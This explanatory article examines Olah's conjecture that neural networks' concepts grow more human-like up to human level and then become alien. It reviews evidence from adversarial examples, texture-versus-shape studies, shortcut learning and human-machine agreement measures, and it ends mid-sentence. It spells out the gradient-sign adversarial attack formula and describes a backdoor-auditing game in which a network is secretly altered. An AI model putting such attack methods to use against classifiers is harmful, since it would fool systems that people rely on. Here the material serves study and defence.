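# Do neural networks learn human-like abstractions, and would superintelligent ones?

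## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers pick a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or guessing the next word of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. In training, the network learns to sort its inputs into internal categories that nobody wrote down. In 2019 a conjecture about those categories reached the AI safety community. It came from Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The conjecture holds that the categories become more like human concepts as networks improve, until the networks are about as capable as people, and then become less like them, because a stronger system will find categories that people struggle to grasp.

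### What it means for a network to have a concept

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that an input produces at a given layer is the network's representation of that input, and each number in it is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Deeper layers capture more abstract patterns: in an image classifier, roughly, edges and curves come early and whole objects late. Researchers call a pattern of this kind a feature. A common working assumption, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts in its account of how networks lose old skills, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations:

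$$a(x) \approx f_1(x)\,\phi_1 + f_2(x)\,\phi_2 + \dots$$

Here $a(x)$ is the representation of the input $x$, each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the $i$-th feature is present in $x$.

Neural networks learn features that help them make predictions. One language model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which helps it continue a text about the orange bridge in San Francisco. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model will learn to tell that bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if and only if the distinction improves its predictions. This gives some reason, though no guarantee, to expect overlap with human concepts, since many distinctions that are useful to people also help predict what people write or photograph.

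An abstraction, or concept, is a category or summary that keeps what matters about many cases and drops the rest, such as "dog" or "temperature". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common practical test for whether a network has a concept, which checks only whether a neuron's activation can classify it, for example by being high for dogs and low for everything else. This test is weak because a neuron that responds to leads and collars might pass it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes a stricter test. If a feature really corresponds to "dog", then turning it up or down by hand should change what the network does about dogs. The survey also warns that a single neuron often serves several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity), so individual neurons may be the wrong place to look.

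The concepts a researcher finds also depend on where the search begins. A researcher can start from a human concept and look for a matching unit, or start from a unit and look for a human concept that describes it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats these as two halves of one relation. Only the second approach can find a category that people lack, and there may be no word for it. *What is Missing?* (2026) allows for such categories because it formally defines a concept as any family of input patterns with a common effect on a neuron. Under this definition, a phrase like "dog snout" is a description that people attach afterwards.

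Those descriptions can be wrong. Olah imagines a neuron that researchers label a golden retriever detector, until they notice that it responds to U-shaped floppy ears on several breeds. The neuron always detected one clear feature, which anyone can understand once it is explained, though few people classify dogs that way.

### The curve

When the conjecture appeared, Olah led Clarity, an interpretability research team at OpenAI. He later co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits him as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening the "black box". Evan Hubinger set out Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (1 November 2019), after long conversations with him. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, and Olah commented on it that it was "pretty accurate".

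Part of the post deals with the worry that interpretability will stop working as AI gets more powerful. Olah hoped for something like reverse compilation, in which researchers turn a network into code that a person can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team offered the working definition that the readable version could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. That is a demanding standard, and whether anyone can meet it depends on how the difficulty grows as models get stronger. Olah had a graph for this, which plotted a model's interpretability against its strength.

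Simple models, which are easy to understand, are at the left edge. A linear regression, for instance, might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, then adding the results. Those two numbers are the whole model, and anyone can look at them.

Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah's explanation is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use confused approximations instead. For example, a small image network without room for a proper ear detector might use a blend of texture and colour that fits most ears but also many other things. People who discuss the graph call this dip the valley of confused abstractions.

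A model with more capacity can represent the concept itself, which makes the model easier to interpret. Olah expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, where models would use crisp concepts that people share. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012.

Past human level, the curve turns down again as models move to concepts that are, in Hubinger's words, "still crisp but now quite alien". An alien concept is one that is useful to the network but that people lack and find hard to acquire. This decline differs from the valley because nothing has gone wrong inside the model. A bigger model would clear up the confusion in the valley but would presumably make this later decline worse, and only better tools or better-taught people would help with it.

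One reader asked Olah where he would put AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without a chance to take it apart, but it seemed to him that it must have abstractions human players lack. He added that the same is true even of ordinary vision models, from which he had learned a great deal about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. He expected the downward slope to look like this, with abstractions that would greatly help anyone who mastered them but that become harder and harder to learn.

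That comment makes the conjecture much more precise than the graph does. It treats alienness as a matter of degree, which researchers could in principle measure by how long a capable person needs to learn a concept from a machine. It also implies that the decline could begin before any system beats people at everything, since the dog-breed features came from a narrow classifier.

Olah described the same picture in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Models start out confused, get crisper, and perhaps at some threshold have "sufficiently alien thoughts" that people can no longer follow. He said that where this threshold lies is an empirical question, and he was not sure that it had to stop people from understanding the models. People cannot hear ultrasound, but they can see it by hooking a microphone to an oscilloscope, and he thought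 interpretability tools might do the same for unfamiliar abstractions.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had independently reached much the same view before Olah's post came out. Shah told the research group AI Impacts that systems would probably become more interpretable as they came to use human concepts, and that sufficiently intelligent ones would find better concepts that are alien to us. Shah put that shift later than Olah did, guessing that a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people could understand. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but Shah had no measurements to support the prediction.

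### How much stood behind it

Very little, by Olah's own account. In December 2022 a post that asked *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* (2022) drew a reply from him in which he said that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously". He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017, as a vague intuition. Behind it lay five informal observations:

- A network with no hidden layer, trained to read handwritten digits, is easy to understand.
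- Add a single hidden layer and it becomes very hard.
- Large convolutional networks (the standard design for images) trained on digits or tiny photographs are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet is noticeably easier, with quite a few neurons that make sense to people.
- InceptionV1 is easier still.

These fit a dip followed by a rise. None of them is evidence for or against the fall beyond human level, so that part of the curve was a guess.

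Even the rise has other possible explanations, and Olah listed several. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and a model with harder data has less opportunity to memorise individual examples. Perhaps memorising makes a network hard to interpret, and capacity has little to do with it. The most rigorous support Olah could cite in the 2021 interview was work by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. That result fits the memorising explanation at least as well as the capacity one, since it came from varying the data.

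Another possible explanation is superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if it lets their directions overlap, but the overlap makes each neuron look like a mix of features. If stronger vision models overlap their features less, they will look more legible even if their concepts are no better. If capacity is the cause, researchers have to wait for better models, but if superposition is the cause, a tool that separates the overlapping directions might make both weak and strong models readable. Olah suspected a mix of causes in vision models and thought superposition was the main one in language models.

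Language models pose another problem for the curve. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose exchange with the author prompted the 2022 post, observed that transformers (the design behind modern language models) with only one layer are easier to interpret than large ones, while tiny image models are really hard to interpret. The author replied that this might still fit the curve, because one-layer transformers could belong on the left with linear regression, and the big models of the day could still be in the valley. That is possible, but a large model that nobody can interpret might be in the valley or past the peak. Unless someone says in advance where human level falls on the bottom axis, almost any observation fits somewhere on the curve. Researchers have since run controlled tests of the rising part of the curve on vision models.

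Daniel Filan had raised more basic doubts in a review of Hubinger's post, about a year after it appeared. Filan thought the best argument against interpretability research was that powerful systems might be too hard to understand, and the curve was the post's only answer to that argument. The evidence for the curve did not seem strong to him. Image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but it is difficult to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network builds them. There were also signs that the resemblance was shallow. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a given neuron, they tend to get bizarre pictures that look like nothing recognizable, which suggests that people do not really know what the neuron represents.

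Filan's other objection is that a system's concepts may be easy to understand but very hard to recover from its parts. This objection would stand even if the evidence were better. Humans easily understand human concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists cannot work them out from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Go programs seemed to Filan to be a similar case. Players had learned a lot from the moves strong programs make and the winning chances they assign, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside one.

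Olah partly answers the comparison with brains. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a neuroscientist can record only a couple of neurons, and only for a limited number of stimuli, while someone studying an artificial network can get the responses of every neuron and read every connection. But by his own estimate in 2021, the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Filan's point also applies to the logic of the argument, because the curve relies on an inference from "the model uses human-like concepts" to "people can read the model", and that inference needs its own support.

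### Separate claims

The graph has one vertical axis, but the argument for it runs together at least two properties, and a third sits in the background.

Human match is how closely a network's concepts, judgements or errors agree with people's. Legibility is how well people can say what a feature responds to, whether or not they use that concept themselves. The floppy-ear neuron is highly legible but a poor human match. Filan worries about the reverse case, where a network has an ordinary concept that nobody can find in the weights.

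Convergence is the tendency of separately trained networks to form similar representations. Olah did not put it on the graph, but his explanation of the valley relies on it. He describes weak models as unable to express "the true abstractions", and if a problem has true abstractions, networks strong enough to express them should end up with the same ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes this idea. Convergence does not guarantee that networks will match humans, since two networks could agree on a concept that no person has.

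| | Up to human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Human match | Stronger networks sort things, and err, more as people do | Agreement with people falls |
| Legibility | After an early dip, people can identify more of what the features respond to | Features stay crisp but take people more and more effort to learn |
| Convergence | Stronger networks agree more with one another | The curve makes no prediction |

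Evidence for one cell of this table is often poor evidence for the cells next to it. A superhuman system is better than the best people at a given task. Several kinds have existed for years, so researchers can already test parts of the right-hand column. But a superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything, and findings about a Go program may not apply to it.

### Why it seemed to matter

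Olah mainly wanted to use interpretability to check systems before release. If inspectors found that a system had learned a dangerous stand-in for its intended goal, its makers could throw it away and try again. His team practised with an auditing game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to work out the change from the internals alone. For instance, the altered network might label any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Both the check and the game depend on inspectors being able to understand the concepts they find.

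On the curve, they would be best able to do so at around human level. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* concludes that interpretability should be useful "all the way up to and including AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities), but perhaps not very far past it. How reassuring this is depends partly on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, there will be a period when researchers can study systems that are both capable and understandable. A sudden jump could take a system from the valley to the alien end of the curve, leaving little time for that study.

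Olah said in 2021 that understanding human-level and somewhat stronger systems, and being confident of their safety, would already be "a pretty big safety win", even if later ones became unreadable. Hubinger suspected that the final drop in legibility occurs only when an unaided human does the reading, and that a person with AI assistance might keep legibility level or even rising. Shah proposed letting systems about ten times as intelligent as people take over aligning anything stronger. Under either plan, people would have to establish that the AI helpers are trustworthy before those helpers become unreadable.

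## What do image classifiers rely on when they recognise something?

Image classifiers are convenient for studying how networks' concepts differ from human ones. Researchers can have a person and a network label the same photograph, then alter it to see which changes affect each one's label. In the 2010s, such experiments found several cues that networks use and people apparently do not. Later work has corrected some of those findings, and newer networks behave differently in some respects.

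### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces a famous case in which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda correctly, then labelled a faintly altered copy "gibbon" with high confidence. A person sees a panda in both. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network that Olah had found easier to interpret than AlexNet.

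An attacker can find such an alteration with the same calculus that trains the network. Training works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and does the calculation for the pixels. Let $L(x, y)$ be the network's error on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast that error rises as each pixel value increases. The simplest attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the error:

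$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, while keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the error for that label.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and very small changes to them can change a classifier's answer. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 networks and limited the change to any pixel value, $\epsilon$, to one level or less. They wanted to compare the networks, and standard attacks aim to bring accuracy down to zero, which would hide the differences. Small changes matter because they add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If changing each number raises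 the score for "gibbon" by 0.0001, together the changes raise it by 15, which can easily outweigh the evidence for a panda.

### Useful patterns that people miss

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial attacks exploit patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice. Researchers had at first tended to treat adversarial examples as a malfunction, perhaps caused by the large number of values in each input or by chance patterns in the training data.

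Their definitions make this precise. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ within the allowed limit:

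$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small changes to the pixels, chosen to fool the classifier, can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour floppy ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

To find out whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could help:

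1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a label at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat". Once every picture has gone through this, nearly the whole collection looks mislabelled to a person.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this collection.
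5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new network had trained on altered pictures of dogs labelled "cat" and cats labelled "ship", yet it usually recognised real cats. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for a network with normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network got 87.9% right and the normally trained one got 96.6%. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network would have done no better than chance, so whatever they added must also occur in real photographs of cats.

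The alteration may add a trace of something visibly cat-like, and Gabriel Goh calculated that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment is much less exposed to this problem. It changes the labels by a fixed rule, so every dog is labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible animal would then label real dogs "cat" and do worse than chance. The networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

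The result also suggests why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five different network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if separate networks pick up the same faint patterns. The networks seem to have converged on patterns that people do not use.

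It also fits poorly with Olah's curve, which puts alien concepts beyond human level, because these features turned up in ordinary classifiers from the mid-2010s. It is unclear whether they count as concepts in his sense, since nobody has shown that they are crisp or that a person could learn them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, suggests that people may lack the visual acuity to see them, or may be unable to take in a pattern spread thinly over a whole image. Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a network relies on such features, nobody can expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

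Two other findings limit this claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern, so at least some adversarial examples are plain malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the features in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Robust features carried over well to these networks, but non-robust ones were of little use. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. If that is right, the faint patterns are real regularities in photographs, but networks converge on them partly because they are trained in the same way.

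### People are slightly sensitive to them too

Several experiments have cast doubt on the assumption behind all this, that people are immune to the alterations. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that people who saw the pictures only briefly made more mistakes on altered ones. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could guess, well above chance, which label a machine would give to a fooling image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues) disputed this, reporting that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

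The best evidence comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Participants looked at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat and, in other blocks of trials, which looked more like a truck. Neither copy looks like a cat or a truck, so the obvious content of the picture could not determine their answers. Participants answered differently about the same pair depending on the question, so a general difference in sharpness or damage cannot explain the result.

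The alterations biased people in the same direction as the networks, but much more weakly. With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, people picked the copy that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the alterations picked it on 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable across 389 participants and grew with larger changes.

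So human vision also registers at least some of the signals that an attack manipulates, though it gives them far less weight. This may not hold for every non-robust feature. Veerabadran and colleagues designed their alterations to fool a group of networks at once, which probably selects for patterns that many visual systems share. People might not respond at all to a pattern that only one network uses.

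### Texture and shape

Adversarial examples are artificial, so a network might still recognise ordinary objects much as people do. A common account in the 2010s was that classifiers combine edges into parts, and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this on convolutional networks (CNNs) with pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. They then had people and networks assign each picture to one of 16 everyday categories.

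Their score is the percentage of answers that named the shape's category, out of all answers that named either the shape's or the texture's. People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. People still saw the cat with elephant skin as a cat, but ResNet-50 classified it as an elephant. AlexNet came closer to people than GoogLeNet did on this test, although Olah ranks GoogLeNet as the more interpretable of the two.

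The training data seem to be a large part of the reason that image classifiers rely so little on whole shapes. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no way of relating distant patches, still has the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. ImageNet therefore puts only weak pressure on a network to learn whole shapes. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape score rose from 22% to 81%.

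### Newer tests of the texture claim

The cue-conflict test was the standard measure for years. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found three faults in it. The "texture" often included colour and bits of outline. It also covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

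Burgert and colleagues also object that the test measures preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such conflicts, so they measured reliance instead, meaning how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is removed. A network may prefer one cue in a conflict and still classify images accurately with either cue alone.

The experiment removes one cue at a time from ordinary pictures. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts. A smoothing filter removes texture but keeps most edges, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

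| | Overall shape broken | Parts broken too | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when the small parts of objects were removed from images, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. But smoothing away texture lowered that network's accuracy by about 20%, compared with about 2% for people.

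The conclusion about texture did not go unchallenged for long. Shuffling tiles and smoothing surfaces may destroy different amounts of information, in which case comparing the two losses is unfair. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on one scale. For each kind of damage they calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, using a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. Their index of damage is the share of this separation that the damage removes:

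$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

They then compared blurring, which degrades texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blurring, which again suggested that the networks relied more on texture. This result is also open to doubt, because the study's own checks show that blurring damages outlines too, and hand-designed measurements may not reflect how much the lost information matters to a network or a person.

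*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 88 people to identify the cues in the original pictures. Their agreement with one another was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the human score of 95.9% less impressive, since people can hardly choose a texture they can't make out. Kim and colleagues then made new pictures, each showing a clear shape or a clear texture by itself, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, which is almost an even balance.

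A network with no preference for texture may still be bad at recognising shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured shape recognition directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it names both, so recognising single tiles is not enough, and chance is below 2%. Training on repainted photographs greatly raises the cue-conflict score but hardly helped on this test. Much of the apparent gain in shape bias may therefore have come from weaker use of texture rather than better use of shape.

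These tests give conflicting answers on whether the old CNNs are texture-biased, depending on how they remove each cue. Even so, CNNs with basic training rely on small-scale detail, whether one calls it texture or local shape, and their performance drops much more than people's when that detail is missing.

Current models have closed much of this gap. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, is close to people in every column of the table. Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. On the anagrams, the best of 86 models approached human scores. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can score very differently on this test. Of two networks with the same transformer design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, about 75%, the one trained on category labels scored 23.6%,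 while SigLIP, trained on pictures with text, scored 77.8%. When Doshi and colleagues prevented the patches in a DINOv2 model from exchanging information with distant patches, its score collapsed, so the model seems to combine information from distant parts of the picture.

Relying more on shape is also not always an improvement. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one designed to favour larger structures. The shape-oriented network was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds, where the coat presumably provides much of the information. People can see and learn to use texture cues of this kind, much as Olah picked up details of dog breeds from vision models.

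### Shortcuts

A classifier can recognise a dog by a feature of the animal, such as its coat pattern. It can also rely on cues that predict the label only because of how the pictures were collected, which researchers call shortcut learning. The usual examples of these cues are backgrounds and watermarks.

Suppose 50 of 100 training photographs show horses, and 10 of those have a small watermark in the corner, added by the photographer who supplied them. A program that answers "horse" only when it finds the watermark would be right about those 10 and the 50 pictures without horses, scoring 60% without any information about horses. A real network would combine the watermark with other cues, and it would help most on the horses that are hard to make out. If the test photographs come from the same collection, the watermark helps there too, so the test score doesn't reveal the fault. The fault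 shows up when pasting the watermark onto a picture of a car changes the answer to "horse", or when the network is tested on horse pictures from another source.

Unlike the faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues, the watermark is something people can see and name, and changing pixels by a few levels will not erase it. But it has nothing to do with horses. An inspector who could read the network's features would easily catch this fault, which is a good argument for interpretability even when those features match human concepts poorly.

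Backgrounds work in the same way but are harder to judge, because grass is some evidence for a cow and people use context too. Doshi and colleagues report that models that do well on the anagrams also tend to rely more on the object and less on the background. Newer models rely on other cues of this sort. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both pictures and text on colour words printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in blue. Across designs and viewing conditions, the models tended to follow the written word rather than the ink colour. In captioned pictures from the web, a word that appears in the image is often a good clue to the caption, so models may have learned to rely on this cue from their training data too.

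### Robust networks and human judgement

If fragile patterns separate networks from people, a network that no longer uses them should be more human-like. Engineers can produce such a network by adversarial training, in which they attack the training pictures and teach the network to label them correctly anyway. Even Swin-L, one of the stronger robust classifiers, gets only 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, and 62.3% under a strong attack that changes each pixel by up to 4 levels.

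There is some evidence that a network's robustness is linked to its similarity to human behaviour. In earlier work on small images, when a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. But across a wide range of models, Hoak and colleagues found that average similarity to human behaviour explained only about 7% of the variation in robustness under their weakest attack, and had no significant relation to robustness under stronger attacks.

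Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They compared four robust classifiers, two at a time, and searched for pictures on which the two confidently disagreed, such as one that was a "lion" to one classifier and a "race car" to the other. They searched among the outputs of an image generator, so the pictures contained object-like forms and not just noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for these 1,008 pictures, with ten judgements per picture.

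Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another network would give opposite answers. The average over the four had to be near 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches any given person. But one network could have consistently matched people's answers while the others did not, and none did, even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

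The 17 other robust classifiers are a better test because they had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements. Reznik and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling of about 86% to 88% by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer. Two people who judged the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time on average, while a network and a person agreed 67.3% of the time. Two networks agreed 67.2% of the time, so on these pictures the networks agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people.

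These pictures were deliberately difficult, and the disagreement would be much smaller on everyday photographs. They show that the networks draw the boundaries between categories differently from people for kinds of images that training barely covered. Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, accuracy or robustness, though a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest trend.

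## How can a network's concepts be compared with a person's?

The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with people on about two thirds of judgements. That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance and with how often people agree with each other. It also measures only the choice of a label. Other measures compare judgements of similarity, or compare activity inside a network with activity inside a brain. Systems can score high on any of these measures and still differ in some important way.

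### Making the same mistakes

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures even if they recognise them in entirely different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. If observers $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong is

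$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, they are both wrong on 12 pictures instead of 4, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets a kappa of 0.5 between equally accurate observers as the agreement expected if the network copied the person on half the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

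That reading fails when accuracies differ, which is a problem for anyone testing Olah's curve. Suppose a person gets 75 out of 100 pictures right and a network gets 95 right. Even if the person also misses all five pictures the network misses, they agree on only 80, and kappa cannot exceed about 0.27. If the network makes no mistakes and the person makes some, kappa is always 0. Kappa can therefore fall as a network becomes more accurate than people, even if its concepts have not become less human-like. Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures hard enough that people get half of them right, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy.

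They also found that kappa is noisy. Even with 400 pictures, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. The general gap between people and networks is still clear despite this noise, but many published differences between vision models are not.

Kappa also leaves out which mistake an observer made. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing, since both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often both gave the same wrong label. People and models could fail on the same low-contrast pictures but choose different wrong answers.

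### Odd one out

Labels reveal little about how someone groups things. In the odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Random guessing would match another person's choice a third of the time. THINGS, a widely used dataset, contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 kinds of object.

A network can take the test without special training. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, researchers take the network's representation of each picture, which is a list of numbers. For every pair of pictures, they compute the dot product by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the network's choice.

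People often disagree on these questions. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, someone might pair the cart with the dog because both pictures contain animals, or with the canoe because both show vehicles. No model can match everyone, so a fair score needs a noise ceiling, the highest agreement a model could reach given how much people agree with one another. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) estimated this ceiling much as Reznik and colleagues did, by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer of the others, using 1,000 triplets each judged by 30 people. The prediction was right 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so a network that matches people on 60% of triplets has covered (60 − 33.3) / (67.8 − 33.3), or about 77%, of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

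Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to mistakes, dividing the agreement between a model and people by the agreement among people on the same kind of picture. They leave out pictures so degraded that people are only guessing, since a model then has nothing to match.

Some of the disagreement among people may come from context rather than noise. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used data in which people compared pictures with a reference picture. When the reference was a deer, people left out the canoe, while a model with fixed similarities left out the dog. Letting the similarities depend on the reference improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%. A single fixed similarity score simplifies how people compare things.

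The choices can also show which properties people rely on. A method from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes each object by a short list of numbers, one for each of a small set of dimensions that nobody names in advance. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of objects $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their lists. The probability that a person picks $k$ as the odd one out is

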